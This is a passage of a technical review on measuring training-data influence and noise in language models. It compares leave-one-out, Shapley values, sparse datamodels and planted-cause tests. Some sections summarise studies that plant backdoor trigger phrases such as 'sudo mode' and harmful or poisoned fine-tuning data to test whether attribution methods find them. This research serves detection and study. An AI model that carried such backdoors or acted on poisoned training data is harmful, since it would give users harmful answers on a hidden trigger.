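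The definition of influence also changes which data looks important. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained two small networks on random subsets of their data and ranked the subsets by each kind of influence. The top tenth by change in mean shared only 8% to 11% of its members with the top tenth by change in variance, about as many as expected by chance. The overlap with the Wasserstein ranking was about half. Of the methods they tested, only differentiating through the training run predicted changes in variance well, so influence functions may miss documents that mainly make the outcome less predictable.

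These wider measures need their own noise baseline because distances, like absolute scores, are never negative, so their noise doesn't average out to zero. With five full-data runs, five leave-one-out runs and a standard deviation of 0.3, the Wasserstein distance for a document with no influence would average at least 0.15. Splitting the full-data runs into two groups of the same size and measuring the distance between them shows how much of a score is noise.

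### Estimating the noise from retraining on subsets

Retraining on random halves of the data makes noise matter less but does not eliminate it. Vary and colleagues measured this noise in 28,000 training runs. They drew 300 or 400 random halves of each of three datasets and trained 20 or 40 models on each half. Their noise-to-signal ratio, λ, is seed variance divided by subset variance, the same ratio given earlier for two of the models.

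If a test uses R seeds per half, noise reduces the measured correlation between predictions and outcomes:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

| Model and data | λ | Share of the correlation left with one seed | With five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| BERT on QNLI questions | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 articles | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

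Adding more halves does not help, because the loss depends only on the number of seeds per half.

The same formula shows why leave-one-out comparisons failed. If the standard deviation is 0.01 across the effects of single documents and 0.3 across seeds, λ is 900. Even perfect scores would then have a correlation with the retraining results of only 0.03 at one run per document, 0.32 at 100 runs and 0.73 at 1,000.

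Subtracting the noise instead of averaging it away requires only two seeds per half. Vary and colleagues compute the variance between the seeds within each half, average it over all halves and divide by the number of seeds. This gives the amount that noise adds to the variance between the halves' average outcomes, which they subtract before computing the correlation. For λ = 3.43 and two seeds, the observed variance is 2.715 times the true variance, and the correction raises a measured correlation of 0.30 to 0.49. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds left much less bias than averaging over 20 seeds without the correction.

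Attribution scores have their own noise, which comes from the trained model they use and from steps such as random projection. Vary and colleagues estimate it separately by computing the scores several times and measuring how much the resulting predictions differ. If c is the ratio of this noise to the signal, averaging E sets of scores gives a correlation 1/√(1 + c/E) times what it would be without the noise. Two sets were usually enough to predict the LDS of much larger averages to within 0.01. Like the LDS, the estimate is unaffected by errors that shift all predictions equally, so a low c does not guarantee an accurate top-share.

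Seeds can be shared here too. In the GPT-2 experiment, every half used the same 20 seeds. A seed's effect on the query cancels in comparisons between halves if it is the same on every half. Any difference in that effect between halves remains as noise.

The ratio λ also gives a rough idea of what leave-one-out retraining could find. Suppose m documents contribute equally, with an influence of s each, and the rest contribute nothing. If the effects add up and m is a small part of the dataset, the variance between random halves is m·s²/4. Putting this into the calculation for unpaired runs gives

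runs of each kind for two standard errors ≈ 2λm

With five runs of each kind, a single contributor's effect would reach two standard errors only if there were at most 13 equal contributors for QNLI and six for WikiText-2. For CIFAR-10, five runs would be too few even if a single image caused all the variation between halves, since that would take seven. The WikiText-2 limit is probably too high, because its λ excludes the noise that cancels when seeds are shared. Near-duplicates that hide one another's effects would lower the limit for all three datasets.

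### The smallest effect the design could have detected

When no document stands out in a leave-one-out experiment, the researcher should work out whether any could have. The smallest effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting is

smallest detectable effect = (t + 0.84) × standard error

Here t is the number of standard errors a score must reach to stand out. For one document chosen in advance, t is about 2. In a search through many documents, t has to be higher because some irrelevant ones will get large scores by luck. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm to 5% requires a t of about 4.1 for 1,000 documents and 4.6 for 10,000.

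Suppose an experiment has 1,000 documents, five unpaired runs without each document, 500 baseline runs and a standard deviation of 0.3 nats between seeds. The standard error is about 0.135, so the smallest detectable effect is 4.9 × 0.135, or 0.66 nats. If training raised the log-probability of a refusal by 3.9 nats, as in the earlier example, at most five documents contributing equally could each have had a detectable effect.

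If 39 of the 1,000 documents contribute 0.1 each and the rest contribute nothing, the origin is concentrated, with all of the influence in 3.9% of the documents. But the scores of those 39 would average 0.14 in absolute size, and the scores of the other 961 would average 0.11. About 220 documents with no influence would score above 0.1, which is the true influence of each contributor. The results would look almost the same if all 1,000 documents had contributed equally.

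A researcher who calls such a result diffuse should therefore report the smallest detectable effect alongside the total to be explained, here 0.66 out of 3.9 nats. If that total were split equally among more than five documents, their individual effects could have gone undetected, so the experiment can't show whether there were 39 contributors or 1,000.

Detecting each of the 39 would take about 216 runs per document, but testing whether the documents differ at all takes far fewer. The researcher can apply the correction of Vary and colleagues to single documents, by computing the variance of the scores across documents and subtracting the part that seed noise explains. If all 1,000 documents contributed equally, the remaining variance would be zero apart from estimation error. In this example, about 22 runs per document would be enough to distinguish it from zero.

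## Redundant documents, random subsets and sparsity penalties

More retraining runs reduce the noise in a document's score. But because a document's effect depends on which other documents are in the training set, a researcher can measure every score perfectly and still overlook the documents from which the model learned a behaviour.

### Fifty copies of one document

Suppose a training set contains 50 near-copies of a document, and any one of them is enough to teach the model a behaviour. The query is 1 higher if the training set contains at least one copy. Leave-one-out retraining gives every copy a score of 0 because the other 49 still teach the behaviour, but removing all 50 lowers the query by 1.

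Methods that average over random subsets give a different answer for each size of subset. A copy makes a difference only in a subset that contains none of the other 49. If each document has a probability p of being in the subset, then

average effect of one copy = (1 − p)^49

The effect is practically zero (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵) when each subset contains half of the data, and 0.37 when each contains 2%.

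The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over subsets of every size. Imagine adding the documents to the training set one at a time, in random order, and crediting each with the change in the query when it arrives:

Shapley value(z) = average over all orders of [f(earlier documents and z) − f(earlier documents)]

Only the first copy added changes the result, and each copy comes first in 1/50 of the orders, so each gets 0.02. *Data Shapley* (2019) derives the formula from fairness conditions, such as giving zero to a document that never changes the result and equal values to two documents whose effects are always equal. Shapley values also add up to the total change in the query, which is 1 here. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0, and the scores from 2% subsets add up to 18.6.

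The size of this sum determines how concentrated the influence looks. Suppose 10,000 other documents each raise the query by 0.0001, whatever else is in the training set. They add 1 in total, so the copies are responsible for half of the combined effect:

| Score | Each copy | All 50 copies | Share of the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Random subsets, 50% of the data | about 0 | about 0 | 0% |
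| Random subsets, 10% of the data | 0.006 | 0.29 | 22% |
| Random subsets, 2% of the data | 0.37 | 18.6 | 95% |
| Shapley value | 0.02 | 1 | 50% |
| Removing all 50 together | – | 1 | 50% |

None of these scores is wrong, yet the copies' share ranges from 0% to 95%. An evaluator who computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) using random halves of the data would not detect the problem. Almost every half contains some of the copies, so the behaviour almost never disappears, and no method loses accuracy by ignoring the copies that cause it.

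Partial redundancy can also have this effect. If each copy closes half of the remaining gap between the untrained and the fully trained behaviour, ten copies close 99.9% of the original gap. Removing one copy reopens only 0.1% of that gap, so the ten leave-one-out scores add up to only 1% of it.

Documents that work only in combination cause the opposite error. If the model learns the behaviour only when all 50 documents are present, removing any one of them lowers the query by 1. Their leave-one-out scores then add up to 50, so they appear to hold 98% of the influence instead of half. Their Shapley values are still 0.02 each, so Shapley values alone cannot distinguish 50 interchangeable documents from 50 indispensable ones.

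*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the effect of redundancy on a toy dataset of eight points in several clusters. Leave-one-out gave zero to every point except one that was alone in its cluster, and Shapley values were smaller in larger clusters. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that someone who duplicates an entire dataset could claim half of its value without adding any information. In attribution, copying a document 50 times raises the effective number of contributors from 1 to 50, although the source of the behaviour is the same.

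The size of the subsets also matters with real data. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) attributed the predictions of image classifiers to the CIFAR-10 training photographs. For one test image, subsets with 10% of the data revealed a group of near-duplicates that subsets with 50% missed. For other images, the larger subsets revealed similar photographs that the smaller ones missed. The paper explains that a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky has many substitutes in a large subset, so no single photograph gets much weight. An unusual image may depend on only a few photographs. Small subsets usually lack most of those, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. Scores from several subset sizes are therefore more informative than scores from one.

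### Adding up scores to predict group effects

Most methods estimate a group's influence by adding up its members' scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) were the first to test this systematically for influence functions, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets. From each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training points, and retrained without each group. Some groups shared a feature, some were clusters of similar points, and others consisted of high-scoring points. The summed scores ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect.

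The method also worked fairly well on naturally occurring groups. For examples in a language dataset, grouped by the crowdworker who wrote them, the rank correlation was 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. Retraining without the 35,000 examples from the most prolific worker made the model's overall test performance worse.

For redundant documents, however, the underestimate can be enormous. Koh and colleagues derive an approximation for removing identical copies of one example from the training data of a linear classifier:

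effect of removing all copies ≈ (sum of their scores) / (1 − h)

Here h is the fraction of the curvature in the copies' direction that comes from the copies. If h is one half, the summed scores are half the real effect. Suppose 50 copies pull a single parameter toward 1 with a squared-error loss, and regularisation as strong as one copy pulls it toward 0. The parameter settles at 0.98, and h is 50/51. Removing the copies lowers the parameter by 0.98, but the summed influence scores predict a fall of only 0.019. Influence functions therefore miss redundant causes for much the same reason as leave-one-out retraining does.

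The high rank correlations on ordinary groups don't rule this out, because h is large only when the removed group leaves few similar examples behind. By choosing groups with very different values of h, the researchers produced a low correlation between summed scores and a closer approximation of the real effect. In another artificial example, the summed scores and the approximation had opposite signs.

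When documents are added instead of removed, summing their individual scores overestimates their combined effect. Adding one copy to a training set that has none raises the query by 1, so the scores for 50 copies predict a rise of 50, but the actual rise is 1. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of examples in the group, which reduces the total when their effects overlap. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that choosing the top-scoring documents ignores such interactions and over-counts near-duplicates.

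Results for neural networks are mixed. Ilyas and colleagues chose groups of 10 to 1,280 training photographs in several ways and retrained without them. The summed scores for each group correlated with the actual changes at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on satellite images. These figures pool small and large groups, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. *GUDA* (2026) tested whether attribution methods could identify the groups of training images whose removal would most affect an image generator's output. On CIFAR-10, two gradient-based methods that score images individually, including TRAK, did worse than a simple measure of visual similarity.

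### Grouping documents before scoring

Redundancy can be handled by grouping related documents first and scoring each group as a unit. Adding up individual scores afterwards doesn't help, because 50 scores of zero add up to zero. In leave-one-out retraining, each run should omit a whole group. In methods that use random subsets, each subset should include all of a group's documents or none. The group of 50 copies then gets its full effect of 1 at any subset size.

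One way to adapt influence functions to groups is to remove the group's contribution from the Hessian before inverting it. In the one-parameter example, this gives exactly the right answer. Koh and colleagues found this correction very accurate on most of their datasets, but it requires inverting a different Hessian for each group. *GUDA* instead makes a trained model unlearn each group, which avoids retraining from scratch.

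Deciding which documents to group is harder. Software that compares text can find near-copies, but not documents that convey the same thing in different words. Clustering documents by their gradients, or grouping them by author, website or the model that generated them, may catch some of these. In the preference data of Blank and colleagues, for example, it was useful to group examples by the pair of models that had written the responses.

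Large groups can make diffuse influence look concentrated. If a researcher divides a million documents into ten groups, the effective number of contributing groups cannot exceed ten. Comparing the groups with random ones of the same sizes shows how much of the concentration comes from the grouping. Suppose 10,000 equal contributors are scattered among the million documents, which are randomly divided into 1,000 groups of 1,000. The top 1% of groups would hold about 2% of the influence by chance. If the documents instead came from 1,000 websites with 1,000 pages each, and the top 1% of websites held 40% of the influence, it would be concentrated in a few websites even if no single page mattered much.

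*Groups Don't Move as One* warns that a group's total can also hide differences between its members. A group that proves influential is therefore worth dividing into smaller groups that are removed separately.

### Datamodels and the L1 penalty

Some estimators favour a concentrated answer from the start. Datamodels, the regressions fitted to models retrained on random subsets, can do this. In their linear form,

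predicted query = w₀ + (sum of the weights wᵢ of the documents in the subset)

*DsDm* (2024) notes that ordinary regression finds the true weights if there are enough training runs. With fewer runs than documents, there are more unknown weights than equations, so many sets of weights fit the results perfectly.

Three documents are enough to show this. Suppose that training on A and C raises the query by 1, and so does training on B and C. Perhaps C has an influence of 1 and the others none, or perhaps A and B each have an influence of 1 and C has none. Both explanations fit perfectly, so the researcher has to add an assumption to choose between them. Ilyas and colleagues assume that a prediction does not depend on every training example, and choose the weights that minimise

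(average squared prediction error) + λ · (|w₁| + … + |w_n|)

The added term is an L1 penalty with strength λ. In the three-document example, a very small L1 penalty gives all the credit to C, because this minimizes the sum of absolute weights. A penalty on the squared weights would give 2/3 to C and 1/3 each to A and B. The L1 penalty makes the influence look more concentrated, even though the data are the same.

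In the simplest case, the L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every weight and sets any weight no larger than that amount to zero. Suppose ten documents have an influence of 1 each and another 1,000 have an influence of 0.1 each, so the ten account for 9% of the total. Subtracting 0.1 leaves the ten with 0.9 each and the others with zero, so the ten appear to account for all of the influence.

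Leaving out the penalty can create the opposite error. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10. Even with more runs than training examples, ordinary regression would give each weight a random error of about 0.004 if the output varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1. Across the 50,000 weights, the absolute errors would add up to about 160, making almost any origin look diffuse. In their tests, 300,000 runs without a penalty gave worse predictions on new subsets than 10,000 runs with a well-chosen one. They set the strength of the penalty separately for each test image, using results from held-out models.

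A sparsity penalty can improve predictions by suppressing noise, so better predictions do not prove that influence is concentrated. Retraining gave more direct evidence. For each of 300 test images, the researchers used the weights to look for a small set of training photographs whose removal would make the model misclassify the image. Removing fewer than 40 photographs was enough for a fifth of the images, and removing 250 or fewer was enough for about half. They retrained without the chosen photographs and confirmed the result for over 90% of the images. The best alternative method needed to remove more than 600 photographs to reach the same fifth. Some predictions therefore depended on a small part of the data, and a less accurate method would have made their origins look far more diffuse.

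### How STRIDE reaches a concentrated answer

Researchers can rarely train as many language models as there are documents, so the assumption behind the penalty has more effect on the answer. STRIDE, the method of Dagli and colleagues, is the clearest example. It assigns each document to 10 of 1,000 random subsets. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activations, meant to imitate training on that subset. Applying the adjustments one at a time to a query produces 1,000 changes in the loss. A regression with an L1 penalty then divides these changes among the documents, which numbered about 11.4 million in the largest experiment.

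The pretraining results look extremely concentrated at every model size:

| Parameters | Documents with non-zero scores (median per query) | Gini coefficient | Correlation with subset retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 million | 54 | 0.988 | 0.15 |
| 537 million | 53 | 0.995 | 0.16 |
| 897 million | 56 | 0.997 | 0.11 |
| 1.38 billion | 56 | 0.998 | 0.12 |

Dagli and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that the method has identified only the most relevant documents for each query. They also found concentrated scores for small image classifiers, and argue that this supports their assumption that influence is sparse. But they say that the L1 penalty enforces the sparsity in the language-model results, so those results cannot confirm that the underlying influence was concentrated.

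The settings make this problem worse. An L1 regression normally gives non-zero weights to no more documents than it has measurements, so with 1,000 subsets it could credit at most about 1,000 of the 11.4 million documents, even if all of them contributed. The penalty was also very strong, at 0.8 times λ_max, which usually means the smallest penalty that sets every weight to zero. If it means that here, a document needs a correlation with the measurements roughly 80% as strong as the best document's to get any credit. Even if the 1,000 measurements were pure noise, more than 100 documents would pass that threshold by chance. The regression would drop some of them because their effects overlap, but a few dozen documents could still get credit from noise alone.

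The nearly constant number of documents the regression returned also fits this explanation. When the researchers checked that 1,000 subsets would be enough, they assumed about 50 influential documents per query, and the regression found 53 to 56.

The concentrated answer would be more credible if the scores predicted the results of retraining accurately. The correlations in the table come from a test with 256 subsets, each containing 30% of the data. Squaring them shows that the scores explain only about 1% to 3% of the variation in the retrained models' outputs. Seed noise and the influence of the millions of documents that scored zero may each account for part of the rest. The researchers also compared one training step on the top-ranked documents with one on random documents. The resulting changes in the log-probability of the test text differed by at most 0.013 nats per token, and the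 sign of the difference varied between models. This is weak evidence that the top documents matter more than others.

On three fine-tuning datasets, the Gini coefficient was lower, between 0.78 and 0.89, and between 17,000 and 36,000 documents had non-zero scores. Dagli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data has a broader influence on each prediction. But the document counts far exceed 1,000, which suggests that the fits used different settings or had not converged. For a fourth dataset, SafeRLHF, they report a Gini coefficient of only 0.12. This figure must be wrong, because 68% of the scores were zero and the coefficient cannot be lower than the fraction of zeros. By the same rule, the pretraining figures should all be above 0.9999. The Gini coefficients are therefore poor evidence for any difference between pretraining and fine-tuning.

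A researcher can check how much of such a result comes from the penalty by shuffling the measurements among the subsets and repeating the regression. Shuffling destroys any real connection with the documents, so if the regression still returns about 54 of them, that number is not evidence about the query. The researcher can also invent a diffuse set of influences, calculate the measurements it would produce, and run the same regression on them. If the answer is concentrated, the method could not have detected a diffuse origin. A third test is to refit the real data with a penalty on squared weights. If both versions predict new subsets equally well, the data do not favour the concentrated answer.

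### Selecting candidates by word overlap

Researchers can also concentrate the measured influence in fewer documents before they compute any scores. Scoring every document takes a lot of compute, so some pipelines first select candidates by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. Documents outside the selection get no score, which effectively sets their influence to zero.

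Suppose 50 of 1,000,000 documents share the query's vocabulary and have an influence of 0.01 each, while 100,000 others have an influence of 0.0001 each. The 50 account for 5% of the total influence. A filter that keeps the 10,000 documents with the most word overlap would retain all 50, but perhaps only 1,000 of the 100,000. The 50 would account for 83% of the influence among the documents it keeps.

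The filter can also hide a concentrated source. If the model learned the behaviour from a few documents in another language, those documents may share no words with the query, so the filter would drop them. The scores of the remaining candidates would then reflect only small influences and noise, and the behaviour's origin would look diffuse.

Word overlap predicts influence poorly. In Dagli and colleagues' pretraining experiments, TF-IDF reached an LDS of 0.08 to 0.10, about half that of STRIDE. On the fine-tuning dataset FLAN, it reached 0.03, compared with 0.19 for STRIDE.

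A researcher can easily check for the bias by scoring a random sample of the rejected documents. In the example, a sample of 10,000 from the 990,000 rejected documents would include about 1,000 contributors with a combined influence of 0.1. Multiplying by 99 gives an estimate of 9.9 for all the rejected documents, with a sampling error of about 3%, and brings the share of the 50 back down to about 5%. The researcher needs to add up the signed scores, because summing absolute values would multiply the noise by 99 as well. A small sample would probably miss a handful of rejected documents with a large influence, so finding a concentrated source in different words also requires a search by meaning or source.

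## Testing a method on causes planted in advance

The errors described so far differ between methods and datasets, and a researcher often cannot tell which matter most in a particular study. A planted test measures their combined effect. The researcher adds a known number of documents that teach the model a new behaviour, trains the model, and runs the attribution method exactly as in the real study. If 100 documents caused the behaviour and the method spreads the influence over hundreds of thousands, it would probably give a diffuse result for any behaviour, so its diffuse results elsewhere are not evidence that the origins are diffuse.

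The researcher also has to train a model without the planted documents to confirm that they are the cause, because a model can still learn a fact when its apparent source is removed from the training data. *Under the Influence* removed every Wikipedia sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many sentences that mentioned only one. The original model had learned about 660 of the tested facts, and the model trained without these sentences lost only 261 of them.

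The researchers tested attribution only on the facts that disappeared. Of the ten sentences that K-FAC scored highest for each fact, 19% on average mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned only one. Some of the sentences with one entity were also in the removed data and may have helped to teach the fact, so the 19% figure may understate how well K-FAC performed.

### Leaked mathematics problems

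Dagli and colleagues planted a clearer cause when they tested STRIDE. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on web text mixed with problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. They leaked 22, 45 or 68 problems, repeating each one 100 times in a training set of about 22,600 examples, and trained three models at each level.

The models solved 82% to 90% of the leaked problems on average, but only 10% to 12% of 500 other problems. The original model solved 12.8% of those other problems, and a model fine-tuned on web text alone solved 2.4%. Training on the leaked problems therefore gave the models specific answers and preserved most of their general ability at mathematics, but only the specific answers have a known, concentrated cause.

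LoGRA, the gradient method with compressed gradients, often missed the planted cause. In one model with 45 leaked problems, the researchers used each problem as a query and checked how LoGRA scored its training copy. For 15 problems, the copy was in the top 0.2% of scores. For 12, it was in the bottom 0.2% with a large negative score, as if training on the problem had made the model worse at it. For the other 18, the score was close to zero.

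Scores near zero for the 100 copies are not strictly wrong, because the copies are redundant, but together they are still a concentrated cause. The negative scores are harder to explain. If the query and the document are the same text, their gradients should be identical, and g · H⁻¹ · g cannot be negative when H has only positive eigenvalues. Either the pipeline treated the two texts differently, for example by counting different tokens toward the loss, or the calculation was numerically unstable.

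The size of the highest scores was also misleading, because a researcher who took one very high score as a sign of memorisation would have suspected the wrong problems. The highest score LoGRA gave any training document averaged about 390,000 for leaked problems and about 1.9 million for problems that had not leaked. Small gradients on memorised text could explain the difference, since they shrink every score for a leaked query.

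Dagli and colleagues report that LoGRA had a recall of 62.1% across all nine models, compared with about 1% for random choice. They counted a problem as found if its copy had one of the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores. STRIDE had a recall of 32.6% on the seven models for which they computed its scores, and the two methods together found 74.2%.

These figures overstate how often the methods found the copies. In the model with 45 leaked problems, LoGRA gave only a third of the copies a high positive score. STRIDE's scores are never negative, and its sparsity penalty sets most of them to zero, so a copy in its bottom 100 was assigned no influence and is a miss, but it is counted as found.

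A third method, AirRep, scored much higher by recognising identical text. It is a text encoder that gives similar texts similar representations, and it placed the right copy in the top ten for 91.9% of leaked problems. Its recall was lower for problems the model had memorised (89.8%) than for those it had not (94.2%). The researchers used a ready-made encoder that took no information from the contaminated models, so its scores would have been the same if nobody had trained a model on the leaked problems. AirRep can therefore help find leaks, but it doesn't measure their effect on the model.

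### Influence functions on harmful data and backdoors

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results from planted tests in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and compared three gradient methods with activation similarity, which measures how similar the model's internal activations are on two texts. Two of the gradient methods, LiSSA and DataInf, approximate the Hessian, and the third is a plain dot product of gradients.

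In one task, the training data contained 20 harmful answers among harmless ones. In another, the researchers planted backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that unlock harmful answers. The remaining tasks had no planted cause. They tested whether the highest-scoring document belonged to the same class as the query, such as the same emotion or the same type of arithmetic problem. The table shows how often the highest-scoring document was of the expected kind for Llama2-7B:

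| Task | Gradient methods | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 93–95% | 98% |
| 20 harmful, 60 harmless | 29–53% | 98% |
| 20 harmful, 230 harmless | 0.1–7% | 98% |
| One backdoor phrase | 72–73% | 100% |
| Five backdoor phrases | 26–43% | 100% |
| Emotions | 27–33% | 89% |
| Grammar exercises | 14–39% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 98–99% | 100% |

The test with 230 harmless examples is the most relevant here, because the researchers confirmed what caused the harmful answers. Fine-tuning on the mix of harmful and harmless examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 0.2% to 90%, while fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone left it at 0.5%. Yet the gradient methods did worse than random choice, which would pick a harmful example 8% of the time. For a question about insider trading, their top documents explained linear regression and paper recycling.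 On Mistral-7B they did slightly better, picking harmful examples 10% to 21% of the time.

The other tasks are weaker evidence because the researchers assumed which documents should be influential. With five backdoor phrases, for example, they counted a document as correct only if it had the same phrase as the query. Documents with the other four phrases also taught the model to give harmful answers and may have contributed to its response.

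Li, Zhao and colleagues name three causes of failure: the approximate Hessian, uncertain convergence and the definition of influence itself. They argue that the Hessian has low rank when researchers fine-tune only a small adapter, so its damped inverse is almost a multiple of the identity matrix and the score reduces to a dot product. In their results, LiSSA scored much like the dot product. But low rank has this effect only if the damping is also much larger than the curvature in the remaining directions, so the gradient methods might have behaved differently with less damping.

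The gradient methods' accuracy was unstable across checkpoints, while activation similarity stayed accurate. This fits the earlier finding that a single checkpoint can be misleading.

Their objection to the definition is less convincing. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved the parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmless data, although only the harmful data changed the model's safety. The researchers conclude that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. But influence functions also use the direction in which the parameters move, so they can distinguish a change that makes a harmful answer more likely from an equally large change that does not.

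### Better results with other methods

No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) report better results on similar tasks in *DATE-LM*. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradient dot product scored 0.55, EK-FAC 0.61, the gradient cosine 0.69 and activation similarity 0.76, so all four methods found much of the planted data.

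The results got worse when the harmless data included safe lookalikes, such as refusals of toxic requests. EK-FAC fell to 0.33 and the gradient cosine to 0.51. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content in text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The gradient methods therefore relied partly on style.

Jiao and colleagues also tested the methods on facts, after swapping names in the training documents so that word overlap would not reveal the source. On the same model, the gradient cosine ranked 58% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 55% for activation similarity, 49% for EK-FAC and 24% for BM25, a measure of word overlap. EK-FAC therefore did not beat activation similarity, although the paper says that attribution consistently beat the simpler baselines.

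Cosines did better than dot products in both tasks, which may partly explain why these results differ from those of Li, Zhao and colleagues, who tested no gradient cosine. Their conclusion that influence functions perform poorly on language models is therefore too broad. But a good ranking does not show that a method measures concentration correctly, because, as the earlier examples showed, a method can put every real contributor at the top and still give most of the attribution mass to noise.

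### A calibration curve

A researcher could test concentration directly by planting 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents in separate training sets, with the same total effect each time, and plotting the method's estimate of the effective number of contributors against the true number. An accurate method's estimates would fall on the diagonal.

No published study appears to have varied the number of training examples behind a planted cause. Li, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of harmless examples but always planted 20 harmful ones. Dagli and colleagues varied the number of leaked problems but always included 100 copies of each. *Under the Influence* leaves the effect of the number of relevant examples to future work.

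The earlier example with 1,000,000 documents shows what such a curve might look like. Suppose the planted documents always have a combined influence of 100, and every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01:

| Planted documents | Influence of each | Reported effective number | Corrected with two sets of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6,500 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 59,000 | 10 |
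| 100 | 1 | 326,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 592,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 636,000 | 10,000 |
| None | – | 637,000 | Undefined |

The reported number rises with the true number at first and then levels off. A result of 59,000 would indicate about ten contributors, but 636,000 could mean 10,000 contributors or none. The corrected numbers follow the diagonal, with a standard error of 14% to 17%, because all the errors in this example are independent. With real scores, any departure from the diagonal would indicate errors that the two sets share. A method with a strong sparsity penalty might fail in the opposite way and report about 50 contributors for every training set.

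Keeping the total effect equal is the difficult part. If 10,000 documents teach a behaviour more strongly than ten do, the signal grows along with the number of contributors, and the curve doesn't separate their effects. The total effect also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites earlier work in which surprisingly few documents were enough to poison a model, regardless of the size of the model or dataset. Once there are enough documents to teach the behaviour, more are mostly redundant.

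A researcher can have each document teach a different invented fact and use the average log-probability of all the planted facts as the query. If there are m facts and each document raises the log-probability of its own fact by 2 nats, removing one document lowers the query by 2/m and removing all of them lowers it by 2. The total effect is the same for every m, and no document can substitute for another. If a model needs several exposures to learn a fact, the researcher can repeat every document equally often and score each document's copies as a group.

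Retraining without the whole planted group would confirm the total effect, with far fewer runs than measuring the effects of single documents. With five runs that include the group and five that leave it out, the standard error would be 0.19 nats, as in the earlier leave-one-out example, which is about a tenth of the 2-nat effect. Running the method on a training set with no planted documents would show what results it produces from noise alone.

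The training data should also include decoys, so that a method cannot succeed by matching text. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote suitable decoys for 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Their "anti-documents" keep an article's topic, names and style but delete or change the facts that answer the test questions. They used the articles to test text retrieval and activation-based methods on nine language models, but not influence functions.

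Much of the necessary software exists. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides a generator of synthetic facts and a test of whether a method retrieves the documents that support them. It also includes MAGIC, which traces influence through a whole training run. On a fine-tuned GPT-2, MAGIC reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.983, compared with 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar. On a small model, a researcher could average MAGIC's scores over several seeds to check whether the planted documents contribute equally, without retraining the model for each document.

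### From planted facts to broad traits

An invented fact is a narrow cause, and a model may learn a broad trait such as sycophancy differently. A method's success in tracing planted facts therefore only weakly supports its finding that a trait has diffuse origins. A method that fails on planted facts may also not fail as badly on traits, because a model can memorise a fact so well that the gradients of its source almost vanish, which is less likely for a trait that the model never learns perfectly.

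*Under the Influence* reports that *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) searched for influential training sentences that did not contain the grammatical construction being tested. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. If a researcher planted example sentences and counted only those as the cause, the count would miss other sentences that contributed.

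In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) came closer to planting a broad trait. They fine-tuned two models on datasets that were half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. The bad half can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Models retrained without the examples that influence functions ranked highest were less malicious. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model much more malicious than training on the full mixture.

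Kowal and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the data can largely determine the trait. But half of the examples were bad, so a small sample containing only bad examples could have a stronger effect than the mixture even if every bad example mattered equally.

Their results also show that the choice of query matters more for a trait than for a fact. When the query was one malicious answer about revenge, influence functions pointed to data about legal terms, tax relief and food, which had more to do with the answer's wording than with its malice. When they measured influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents malice, the top data concerned subjects such as crime, slavery and conspiracy theories. A query based on a single answer could therefore make a trait look diffuse by spreading influence over documents that explain only the answer's wording.

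For a broad trait, the true number of contributors is also hard to establish. Paulo and colleagues say they do not know the real effect of any single bad-advice example, because measuring it would take very expensive retraining. The preference pairs of Blank and colleagues might be a better starting point. They were written by a large and a small Qwen model, training on them reliably produces sycophancy, and a researcher can choose how many to include. But ten such pairs would probably have no measurable effect, so this kind of test could show whether a method recognises a diffuse origin but not whether it would recognise a concentrated one.

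## Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining

Even when the cause of a behaviour is unknown, a researcher can delete the documents that a method ranked highest, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens. Repeating this with larger deletions gives a removal curve. The deletions depend only on the order of the scores. A constant offset or a background of small errors can badly distort a top-share, but it has little effect on the curve because the same documents are still ranked highest.

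### Reading a removal curve

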